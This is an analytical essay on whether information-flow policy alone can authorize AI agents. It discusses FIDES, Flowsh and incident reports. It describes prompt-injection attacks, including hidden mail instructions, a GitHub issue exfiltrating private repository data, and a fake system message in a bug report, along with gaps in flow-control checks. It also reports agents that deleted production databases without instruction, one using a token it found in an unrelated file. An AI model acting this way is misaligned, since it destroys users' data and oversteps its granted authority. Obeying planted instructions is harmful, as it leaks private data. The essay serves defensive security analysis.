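# What is lost when agent authorization is reduced to information-flow policy

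## What would it mean to authorize an agent by data flow alone?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model answers with either text or a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function such as sending mail or deleting a record. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft design for a command line that agents can use more safely, starts from this description of an agent.

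Suppose an assistant in the accounts department of a small firm has four tools: read_mail, send_mail, pay_invoice and delete_record. A bookkeeper tells it to pay the March invoice from a supplier called Harlow. The invoice is for £1,240 and is stored in the firm's accounting application as a record the firm trusts. Nobody has told the assistant which tools to call, or in what order. It might pay straight from the record, or first search the mailbox for anything Harlow has written about the bill. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that authorization is difficult here because an agent decides on its requests as it goes, whereas trusted code fixed the requests of older programs in advance.

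Today's coding agents rely on two main safeguards, according to Kim and colleagues: asking a person before each risky step, and running code in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and services it can reach. People tire of approving steps, and Anthropic has reported that users approve roughly 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. A sandbox doesn't depend on a person's attention, but its rules can be too coarse. Fetching a page from a public website is usually harmless, unless the agent has written a confidential figure into the page's address, and a fixed list of permitted sites treats both requests alike.

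Much recent work on agent security addresses prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as text, so it may follow instructions that someone has hidden in the material it reads. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, which an attacker types into the prompt, from indirect injection, which an attacker puts in an email, web page or file that the agent later opens. It adds a case with no hidden instruction, in which an invoice lists the attacker's bank account and the agent pays the attacker while following exactly the plan its user had in mind.

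### What authorization ordinarily settles

Authorization means answering a question that Wei and Xiong give in its classical form: "May this subject perform this operation on this object, under these conditions?" For the accounts assistant, the full question would be whether it may pay this invoice, in this amount, today, on behalf of this bookkeeper, to settle the March bill. A change in conditions such as the amount, date or purpose can change the answer, even when the assistant, the operation and the invoice stay the same.

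*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between permissions, grants, and approvals. A permission covers one specific operation or access. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, of a sensitive step or a wider grant. The presence of a tool shows only what the agent is able to call, not whether it has any of these. The survey also gives an example of how a decision can lose its restrictions before it is enforced. A user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system turns that into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service correctly finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

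Textbooks describe authorization with an access matrix, a table with a row for each program, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. Most computers consult something like it through ambient authority, in which a program names an object and the system checks whose account the program runs under. If the accounts assistant runs under the bookkeeper's login, it can delete every record the bookkeeper can delete, whatever its task. The main alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants the right to use it in stated ways. For example, a file handle opened for reading lets the program that holds it read that one file and gives it no right to any other. Capabilities support the principle of least privilege, that a component should have only the permissions its task needs. They also address an old problem called the confused deputy,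 in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it holds for another purpose.

### Labels, lattices and two classical rules

Under information-flow control, or flow control for short, the system labels each piece of data, carries the label along as programs use the data, and checks it before the data leaves or influences an action. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it.

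The mathematics comes from Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which describes a flow policy with three parts: a set of security classes (the labels), a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operation A ⊕ B that gives the class of anything computed from both. A system is secure in this sense if no sequence of operations can produce a flow that violates the relation. Under a few mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, which for practical purposes means that any two labels have a single least restrictive label that respects both.

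Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the firm's ledger, while Ben, Chloe and Dev may read its contract with Harlow. Someone writes a summary that draws on both. Only Ben and Chloe may read the summary, because only they could have read both sources:

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ⊕ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

Here, two labels are combined by intersecting their sets of readers, so only someone allowed to read both inputs can read the result. Kim and colleagues use this scheme for agents. Integrity labels combine just as cautiously, so mixing trusted data with untrusted data gives untrusted data.

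Denning defines information flow to include more than copying: information flows from one place to another whenever the first affects the value of the second. Suppose a program contains the line "if a = 0 then b := 0", and b starts out nonzero. Anyone who inspects b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. She calls this an implicit flow. An analyst can find such dependencies in an ordinary program by reading the code, but a language model has no equivalent line to inspect, so a cautious designer assumes that everything in the conversation may have shaped the next tool call. The agent system FIDES, for example, keeps one running label for the whole context.

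Two rules from the 1970s still supply most of the content of flow policies. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) laid the foundations of the confidentiality rule, which *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), a survey, states in two halves. A program may read an object only if the program's security level is at least as high as the object's, and it may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as its own. The writing half protects against programs that leak what they read. Suppose a secret-level user opens a secret file in a text editor containing hostile code, and the editor quietly tries to save a copy where the public can read it. The rule blocks that copy without anyone having to inspect the editor.

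Sandhu also notes that an unclassified program may write to a secret file, and so may damage or destroy it, because the write moves nothing secret downward. Some systems prevent this by letting programs write only at their own level.

The integrity rule reverses the confidentiality rule. It comes from Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. In its strict form, a program may read only data of at least its own integrity level and may write only to objects at or below that level, so doubtful data never reaches anything more trusted. This keeps the attacker's account number on the invoice from reaching the payment tool, provided the tool requires trusted input.

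The two rules are mirror images, but the problems they address are less symmetrical. A program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce bad data even if it has read none. The Purdue University lecture notes *CS590U Access Control* mention this difference and conclude that integrity requires some trust in the program itself. Biba had already assumed such trust. He supposes that an outside authority has checked that a component behaves properly, and considers only how to keep others from corrupting it. A component that is malicious or, "more likely, incorrect" from the start is what his report calls an internal threat, which MITRE leaves to program verification. That division of labour was reasonable for a payroll routine in 1977, but nobody has verified a language model in this sense. Wei and Xiong observe that the classical principles were developed around programs with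 specified behaviour, whereas a model's behaviour is sampled.

### The reduction

The proposal under examination takes flow control and makes it the whole of authorization. The system authorizes an action if and only if its flow policy allows the movement of data that the action causes. Write F(*a*) for the set of pairs (x, y) such that action *a* moves information from x to y, and L(x) for the label on x. Then the reduction is:

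authorize *a* ⇔ L(x) → L(y) for every pair (x, y) in F(*a*)

The classical models treat permitted flow as necessary for an access, but not sufficient. Sandhu states explicitly that the lattice rules are "only if" conditions, and that a program must also have the operation listed in the access matrix, whatever the labels allow. Denning deliberately left some requirements out of her model, including control over which code a process may execute, and concluded that a practical system "needs both access and flow control". The reduction drops the matrix and treats the necessary condition as sufficient. An action that causes no flow, or only permitted flows, is therefore allowed, whatever else it does. The cases to worry about are harms within a permitted channel, where an agent does damage through an operation the flow policy allows, on data the agent may use.

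The reduction comes in a coarse form and a fine form, and arguments about it go wrong when people slide between them.

In the coarse form, the units are sandboxes. The mailbox might be one, the accounting application another and the open internet a third. The policy lists which sandboxes may pass data to which others, and the agent can act freely inside each one. IsolateGPT, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, has a matching architecture because it keeps each application's context separate and mediates what passes between them. A team that gives a coding agent a network allowlist and turns off the approval prompts also comes close to the coarse form.

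The fine form labels every value. A tool call then counts as a flow into the tool, both of its arguments and of whatever influenced the decision to make the call. Kim and colleagues describe two such checks. For confidentiality, data may leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers. For integrity, an action may go ahead only if the context and all the relevant arguments are trusted. The context is trusted when everything the agent has read so far comes from sources that may influence its actions. Unlike the coarse form, the fine form can distinguish two payments from the same account when one takes its amount from the firm's own record and the other from a stranger's email.

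Hardly anyone outright defends authorizing agents by data flow alone. *Securing Agents Without Defeating Their Purpose*, a post by the authorization vendor Oso, is the closest thing to a popular statement of the idea. In its example, a lawyer lets an agent read and send email. Once the agent has read a message, it may write only to the people on that message, so it can follow up with a client but cannot pass the client's affairs to opposing counsel. The rule governs what the agent may send, and to whom, given what it has seen, rather than whether it may send email at all. This is purely flow control, although the post's broader principle, that permissions should narrow with what an agent has already done, could cover more than data flow. Oso enforces the policy at the network level, so one policy covers every agent a company runs. The post describes a demonstration and gives no measurements.

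In the research literature, Flowsh comes nearest to the fine form. Its flow checks determine which effects of a command are safe to allow without approval. A baseline sandbox policy still forbids some accesses outright, and a person decides whether to allow whatever the checks hold back, so authorization is reduced to data flow only for actions that run unattended. Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on a set of knowledge-work tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Task completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively.

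Most designers of flow systems propose them as one layer among several. Girrens and Wang exclude from their threat model alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. Zhou and Zhang list four families of mechanism: policy specification, identity and delegation, flow control, and the enforcement of rules on actions and resources. Wei and Xiong make flow one of five "control planes". They define an agent's authority as a set of effects: the resources it reads, the data it discloses and to whom, the state it changes, and the money it spends, the last two of which do not appear to be movements of data.

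The reduction is still worth considering because it would take less work than ordinary authorization, which requires someone to write down, for every application, what each operation does and when it is acceptable. A flow policy needs only a list of sources, a list of destinations and a rule about which sources may send data to which destinations. It applies without change to an application that nobody has modelled, and a simple program can enforce it without judging what the agent is trying to do. If it also stopped the harms that matter, there would be little reason to build anything else.

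### Four ways to get Harlow's invoice wrong

The accounts assistant is a small test case. The firm lets its accounts staff read the ledger and supplier records, and lets the assistant use them on the staff's behalf. The firm trusts those records and the bookkeeper's instruction, but not mail from outside. Both pay_invoice and delete_record act through the accounting application, which the assistant has permission to use. The job is to pay Harlow £1,240 once. Here are four ways it can fail.

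- **Failure A.** The assistant searches the mailbox and opens a message from a stranger. The text contains a hidden instruction to send the ledger to an outside address, and the assistant calls send_mail and does so.
- **Failure B.** The assistant reads the invoice record and calls pay_invoice for £12,400.
- **Failure C.** The assistant calls pay_invoice for £1,240 and the call times out. With no confirmation in hand, it calls again. The first payment had in fact gone through, and Harlow now has £2,480.
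- **Failure D.** The assistant pays the right sum once. Then, while tidying up, it calls delete_record on Harlow's record.

Failure A is the only one that an outsider helps cause. In the other three, the assistant has read only the bookkeeper's instruction, the firm's own records and the accounting application's replies.

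## How does a flow policy decide whether an agent may act?

FIDES is a flow-control system for agents that Microsoft researchers published in 2025 and the company has since built into some of its software. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a change to the ordinary loop in which a model calls tools. The model still proposes every step, but a separate program, the policy engine, decides whether each proposed tool call may run. The engine compares labels and never interprets the text of an email or web page, so clever wording there cannot change its decision.

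### Labels, joins and the check

FIDES labels each message, tool-call argument, tool result and piece of stored data for both integrity and confidentiality. By default, the developer's instructions and the user's request start out trusted and public. The tool that fetches other data labels it through a small wrapper function. For an email, the wrapper lists the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a guess, since someone may have shared the email more widely.

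Labels combine as they did for the summary of the ledger and the contract. Costa and colleagues call this operation, written ⊕ as before, a join. In its simplest version, one turn of the loop works like this:

1. The loop sends the conversation to the model. The model's answer takes the joined label of the whole conversation.
2. If the answer is a tool call, the policy engine checks the label on the decision to make the call and the labels on the arguments. If the check fails, the tool does not run.
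3. If the check passes, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the label on the decision, the labels on the arguments and the labels on any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have changed takes the same label.
4. The loop adds the result to the conversation and joins the two labels. The outcome is the new context label.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 2, which Flowsh later adopted. Suppose the model proposes to call a tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and write L(*f*) for the label on the decision to call it. The first policy covers consequential actions, such as paying money or deleting a file:

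allow the call only if L(*f*) ⊕ L(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ L(*a*ₙ) is trusted

The second covers tools that send data somewhere. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set of people who can read the channel, everyone in R must also be in S:

allow the call only if R ⊆ S

Failure A, in which a stranger's message tells the accounts assistant to send out the ledger, shows both policies at work.

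| Step | Label on the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper makes the request | trusted; anyone may read | trusted; anyone |
| The assistant opens the stranger's message | untrusted; bookkeeper and stranger | untrusted; bookkeeper and stranger |
| The assistant reads the ledger | trusted; accounts staff | untrusted; bookkeeper |
| The assistant calls send_mail to the outside address | none, because the call never runs | unchanged |

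The first policy blocks the email because the context is untrusted, and the second blocks it because the outside address is not among the permitted readers. Either policy alone would block this email. But Costa and colleagues point out that the second policy alone does not prevent prompt injection, since a hidden instruction could still make the assistant send mail, though only to people already entitled to read its contents. The first policy alone lets an agent send restricted data to new readers if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, because such a release is probably intentional. In the FIDES tests, an email could be sent if it satisfied either policy, and the email in failure A satisfies neither.

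The same loop could also enforce rules that don't depend on labels. Costa and colleagues mention that an extended version could record the agent's actions and check any condition on that history, such as that no invoice is paid twice. This would make the policy engine more useful, but authorization would no longer depend on data flow alone.

### Keeping the context trusted

In the table, the context stays untrusted for the rest of the session, so the assistant cannot pay Harlow's genuine invoice either. An accounts department would have little use for an assistant that cannot make payments after opening its mail.

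FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks each part of it against the context label. If adding a part would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as #read_emails_0. The rest of the result appears as usual. The hidden text never enters the conversation, so the context label does not change.

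The model can still use the text by passing the variable to another tool. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the top three emails in the mailbox to a colleague on Slack. The planning model calls read_emails, then calls send_message with #read_emails_0 as the body, and FIDES fills in the real text. The decision to send and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context, while the body keeps its untrusted label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body.

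Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text, such as summarising it. FIDES gives that job to a second, isolated model with no tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern, and Zhou and Zhang describe another system, CaMeL, that also separates planning from data processing. In FIDES, the isolated model's answer goes into a new variable, which keeps the restrictions on whatever the model read. An attacker can still corrupt the answer, and Costa and colleagues give the example of an email whose instructions produce an empty summary. But those instructions cannot make the isolated model send or delete anything, because it has no tools.

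Hiding text in a variable works less well when the next step depends on what the text says. If the user asks the agent to look for a meeting request and put it in the calendar, the planning model needs to check whether there is one. It can open the variable, which leaves its context untrusted from then on. Or it can send a yes-or-no question to the isolated model and get back a one-bit answer, which a policy may accept. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. They make up 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, but 44% of the banking tasks.

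With hiding, failure A would probably never reach the check, because the stranger's message would be stored in a variable and the planning model would not see the instruction. If the model opened the variable, the policy engine would block the email as before.

### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues show that this loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take any run of the agent and write down the actions it took. Their combined effect is a function *g*, which turns the stored data at the start into the stored data at the end. Now take two possible starting points, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Explicit secrecy requires that:

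if *d*₁ and *d*₂ agree on all public data, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) agree on all public data

If someone changed only the secrets and repeated exactly the same actions, the public data would be the same. The formal treatment assumes a deterministic model, and in practice this guarantee depends on correct labels.

The definition holds the actions fixed, so it does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential credit report and then opens one of two public web pages, depending on the verdict. Neither request contains any text from the report, but someone who can see both sites' traffic learns the verdict. This is an implicit flow, like the one in Denning's one-line program. The model also excludes timing and the length of network packets.

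A stronger property, noninterference, would cover implicit flows. It requires that changing a secret never changes anything a public observer sees. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents. Once an agent had called any tool that might read a secret, it effectively could no longer call one that might write anything public.

Other systems do track implicit flows. Zhou and Zhang report that LLMbda, a formal model of agent conversations and generated code, has machine-checked noninterference results. SPA has the model write the whole plan before any tool runs, so a checker can examine every branch in advance. If the plan contains a step such as "if the email mentions a refund, pay it", the payment inherits the email's untrusted label. On AgentDojo, Girrens and Wang found that SPA's flow checks cut the attack success rate to zero but reduced the share of tasks completed from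 53.0% to 29.0%. Completion fell mainly because many legitimate tasks use outside data to decide on a protected action.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues also trust the user's messages, the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. They assume the attacker can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. But Costa and colleagues grant that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted, such as misinterpreting the user or making unnecessary tool calls, and that these mistakes could have consequences similar to those of an attack.

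*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES, states that flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not in general, because it cannot rule out hallucinations or misreadings. Kim and colleagues add that a stricter flow policy would catch some of the model's own errors. A policy without the exception for trusted contexts will stop a confidential file from going to the wrong reader even when no attacker is involved, but it will also lead to more requests for approval on harmless tasks.

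### What the tests found

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Costa and colleagues paired each of its 97 user tasks with every attack written for the same setting. In these attacks, the attacker knows the agent's tools and can plant instructions in the data those tools return. The researchers treated a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, and averaged their results over five runs.

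With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner, which puts every tool result straight into the conversation. FIDES let 21 through when it used hiding but no checks, and the best statistical defence in the comparison let 20 through. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against any planner.

That zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded some successes with the checks on, and Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand. In some cases, AgentDojo had counted a tool call that the policy engine had blocked. In others, the attack only changed the wording of the agent's answer, for example to recommend a particular place to visit. In a third group, the policies allowed the action. One attack made the agent create a calendar event with no participants, which was permitted because it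 leaked nothing. An attacker could have filled a user's calendar with junk this way, and the reported number of successful attacks would still have been zero.

The tests also used a weaker form of the first policy for send_money, among other tools. It checked the label on the decision to call a tool but ignored the labels on the arguments. In the case of the invoice that lists an attacker's bank account, an agent in a trusted context could pass the account number from a hidden variable straight into a payment. The policy as written in the formula would block that payment, but the version in the tests would allow it.

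The next table gives the average share of tasks completed across the four settings when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic planner, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that, when both agents had the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. They also report that the hiding machinery reduces completed tasks by only 6.3%, but that figure is for o1 with the checks off, and the equivalent for GPT-4o is 23.7%. A firm deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably care more about the difference between an unprotected agent and a protected one. With o1, the unprotected agent finished 84.0% of the tasks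 and the protected one finished 60.8%.

Many of the failures were intended, because banking tasks often ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. One success is more worrying. A task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The descriptions of the transactions were in hidden variables that the agent never opened, so it lacked the information it needed to judge them. It saw a large amount, guessed that the transaction was suspicious and changed the password. Costa and colleagues say that the policy should have blocked this task, but that the agent violated nothing because the context was still trusted.

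Newer models do better, especially when they are given the labels and policies. Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare a protected agent with an unprotected one that acts freely, because real products usually require a person's approval before each consequential action. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking for approval. With GPT-5, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 35.1% of the tasks this way, and FIDES finished 57.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 72.7%. It gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can look for a plan that satisfies them. With unlimited approvals, FIDES finished 78.9% and Prudentia 80.0%, but FIDES needed about 41 approvals across all the tasks it completed, and Prudentia about 7. The comparison assumes that the person giving approval would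 catch any attack.

The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the FIDES policy, and 62.5% under rules that authorized individual actions and arguments using records of where the data came from. Both runs also used the benchmark's built-in defence. Part of the loss in completed tasks under FIDES may therefore come from judging the whole context at once.

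Kim and colleagues tested an even newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in the Flowsh command line on their own knowledge-work tasks. They assumed that once an attacker's text reached the model, the attacker dictated everything it did next. Nobody was available to approve actions. Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks, while a permissive sandbox let all 51 through. On ordinary tasks, the agent finished all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that added untrusted data but nothing confidential. When a task involved both untrusted and confidential data, it finished 6 of 27 runs. A stronger model can find a permitted plan if one exists, but it cannot complete a task if the policy forbids every way of doing it.

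### Microsoft and GitHub put it to use

In 2026, Microsoft and GitHub added flow control to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, and the Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by members of the FIDES team, describes both implementations. In Copilot CLI, the feature is experimental and users have to switch it on. The agent keeps a context label, updates it after every tool result and checks it before certain tool calls. So far, the feature covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server. The Agent Framework also includes the hidden variables and the isolated model.

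The first example in the post is an attack that researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. A malicious user opens an issue (a public bug report or request) in a company's public code repository, asking for information from one of the company's private repositories to be posted as a comment. A developer with access to both repositories asks an agent to handle the issue. Without flow control, the agent reads the issue, fetches the private material and publishes it.

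Flow control labels the issue "untrusted" and the private material "private". Once the agent has read both, its context carries both labels, and a policy forbids it to post to a public channel. If the agent works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, it can finish without interruption.

The check applies to the comment, not to the earlier reading of the private material. Microsoft's documentation for the Agent Framework describes a similar attack, in which a report about a broken build on macOS contains a fake system message with instructions to read a file of secrets and post its contents. The framework lets the agent read the file, which makes the context private. It then refuses the comment because the developer has set the comment tool to accept only public data. The developer has also set the tool that writes files to refuse any untrusted context, so the report cannot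 make the agent overwrite anything.

The second example in the post has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but is not allowed to see them yet. After the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

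The agent therefore cannot send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in on the original email, the label would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could have gone out. The example shows that flow control can prevent an honest indiscretion as well as an attack. It also shows how blunt the check is. A reply to Marco that contained only an apology for the delay would need Alex's permission too, and so would a reply to Priya about her own figures. (Microsoft's sample policy for a messaging tool is more lenient, since it lets any message through if the context is trusted.)

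Both examples depend on somebody having chosen sensible labels. The Microsoft post describes issues in private repositories as trusted, but GitHub's labelling code, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, always treats issues as untrusted because an attacker could control their contents. The code treats files in a private repository as trusted because only collaborators can change them, and files in a public repository as untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them. When a search covers several repositories, the whole result is labelled private if any of them is private. These choices are reasonable, but they are judgements about who might be dangerous, and the policy engine applies them without checking them.

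Missing labels present a similar problem. The Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. Microsoft calls this secure by default, which is true for integrity, since unlabelled data cannot trigger a protected action. But the default is lenient on confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads customer records, the framework will treat those records as public.

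The post also suggests a shortcut for tools that have no flow policy. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only, as open to the outside world or as destructive. A read-only tool that is closed to the outside world could always run, and one that is open to it could run if all its arguments were public. For destructive tools, Microsoft suggests that user review may always be appropriate. Because this last rule depends on the action, it would send a deletion to a person for review even if the context were trusted and no data went anywhere. The post offers the rule as an option and does not claim that Copilot CLI works this way, but its inclusion suggests that a team working on flow control saw a need for a rule about the action when a tool can destroy something.

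### Two rules of thumb

For developers who don't label their data, two popular rules of thumb offer a rougher version of the same protection. They are based on what an agent can do in general and don't require tracking what it has actually read.

In June 2025, Willison described the "lethal trifecta" that leaves an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three breaks the attack. The GitHub issue attack needs all three, and the policy that stops it prevents the agent from combining them in one run.

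In October 2025, Meta extended the idea with its "Agents Rule of Two". Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision. The important addition is "change state", which covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

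If the firm takes away the accounts assistant's send_mail tool and any other way of sending data outside, the lethal trifecta is incomplete, because the assistant cannot pass the ledger to a stranger. But the mailbox could still contain a hidden instruction to delete Harlow's record. The Rule of Two covers this case, because the assistant reads untrusted mail, has access to the firm's accounts and can change them. FIDES's first policy also covers it, as long as somebody has marked delete_record as a consequential action.

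All of these protections mainly target agents that read untrusted input. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers can do without FIDES if all of an agent's inputs come from a single trusted source and all its outputs go to a single trusted destination. The Rule of Two would likewise let the accounts assistant work unsupervised on the firm's own records, as it does in failures B to D.

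## What harm have agents done without any forbidden transfer of data?

The accounts assistant is fictional, but real agents have made mistakes much like failures B to D. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 left enough evidence to test a flow policy against them. As far as anyone has reported, none of the agents worked under such a policy, so the test means applying the rules by hand to what each agent read and did.

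A coarse policy checks whether the agent sent data outside its permitted destinations. A fine policy applies the two FIDES checks, an integrity check on consequential actions and a confidentiality check on data the agent sends out. GitHub's labelling conventions are a reasonable guide to what counts as trusted.

### A company's database, deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in a test environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried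 to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. That volume held the live database.

Accounts differ over which credential the agent used, but the two companies' statements are compatible. Crane says the agent found a Railway token, a secret string that a program presents instead of a password, in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a long-lived token stored on the user's machine, with access to everything in the account. The agent therefore used a token meant for managing domains that could also delete production data. The companies disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a weaker one. He says every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab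 says Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment but didn't make the choice obvious.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation is weak evidence, because the model wrote it afterwards and it may be plausible but untrue. But Abdelwahab independently confirms that the agent found the token and used it to delete a production volume without being instructed to.

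In both accounts, everything the agent is known to have read came from the company's own files and systems, so a label system would very probably have labeled that context trusted. The token and the volume's identifier came from the same places, so the integrity check would have passed. The confidentiality check would have passed too, because the request sent both items to Railway, which had issued them. A coarse policy would probably have allowed the request too, because an agent that works on services hosted by Railway usually needs to reach Railway, and the same address handles requests about test and production volumes.

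The agent also wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation before running the command. Under a strict labelling scheme, that omission would have helped the deletion go through. A cautious developer might label everything on the public web untrusted, including the documentation, and an agent that looked up a destructive command there would then be blocked from running it. The developer could avoid this by listing the documentation as a trusted source, but would have to think of it beforehand.

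Flow control could still have stopped this deletion. The confidentiality label on the token could have listed the command that manages domains as the only permitted recipient. The agent copied the token into a request it had written itself, and that copy would have failed the check. A coarse policy that kept the file out of the test sandbox could also have prevented the deletion. Crane wouldn't have needed to know how powerful the token was if the system had restricted every stored credential by default to the program it was meant for.

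This counts in favour of flow control, although the label would have protected the token rather than the database. If the agent's ordinary working credential had carried the same powers, flow control would have allowed the same request.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect vehicles, and the firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than his first post suggested, but his customers had still spent a weekend on emergency work.

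### A live database used as scratch space

Three months later, another agent wiped another production database, this time with access its user had deliberately granted. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. A developer who was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

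The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with the code that depends on it. Prisma records changes to the structure in files called migrations. To determine the structure that a series of migrations produces, older versions of Prisma replay them in a disposable copy called a shadow database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of the structure, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's.

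*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post from the company behind Prisma, explains why this was so destructive. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. It usually creates that database itself, but hosting providers often don't allow this, so users have to enter an address by hand. Prisma's documentation warns them not to enter the address of the real database.

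The command reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about tools. Two tables disappeared because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated migrations that didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

All of this rests on one Reddit user's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports, but two appear to be write-ups of the original post. Madden also mentions the case, citing posts on X, but can confirm only that such a wipe is possible.

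A coarse policy would have allowed the command, since the agent had permission to reach the database and sent nothing anywhere else. In the earlier notation, F(*a*) includes two obvious flows. The database's address went from the project's settings to Prisma, and the contents of the old migration files went into the database. The developer controlled both sources and both destinations. Erasing the tables sent their contents nowhere, but it was a flow in Denning's sense, because the agent's decision affected what the database contained. The result of the integrity check would depend on whether the agent's context was trusted.

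If visitors to the site had written the reviews and the agent had read any, a strict label system would have marked the agent's context as untrusted. The integrity check might then have blocked the command and saved the database. This would have been luck, because the same check would have blocked a correct repair, and it would have let the wipe through if the agent had read only the developer's code. The check would also have worked only if somebody had classified the command as consequential, and the command's consequences are easy to miss when its name suggests that it only compares things.

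Madden, who is promoting a new version of Prisma, argues that losses like this are failures of the tool rather than the agent. The new version has no shadow database, and each migration records the database version it starts from and will not run on any other. This checks the object of the action, regardless of whether the agent's context is trusted.

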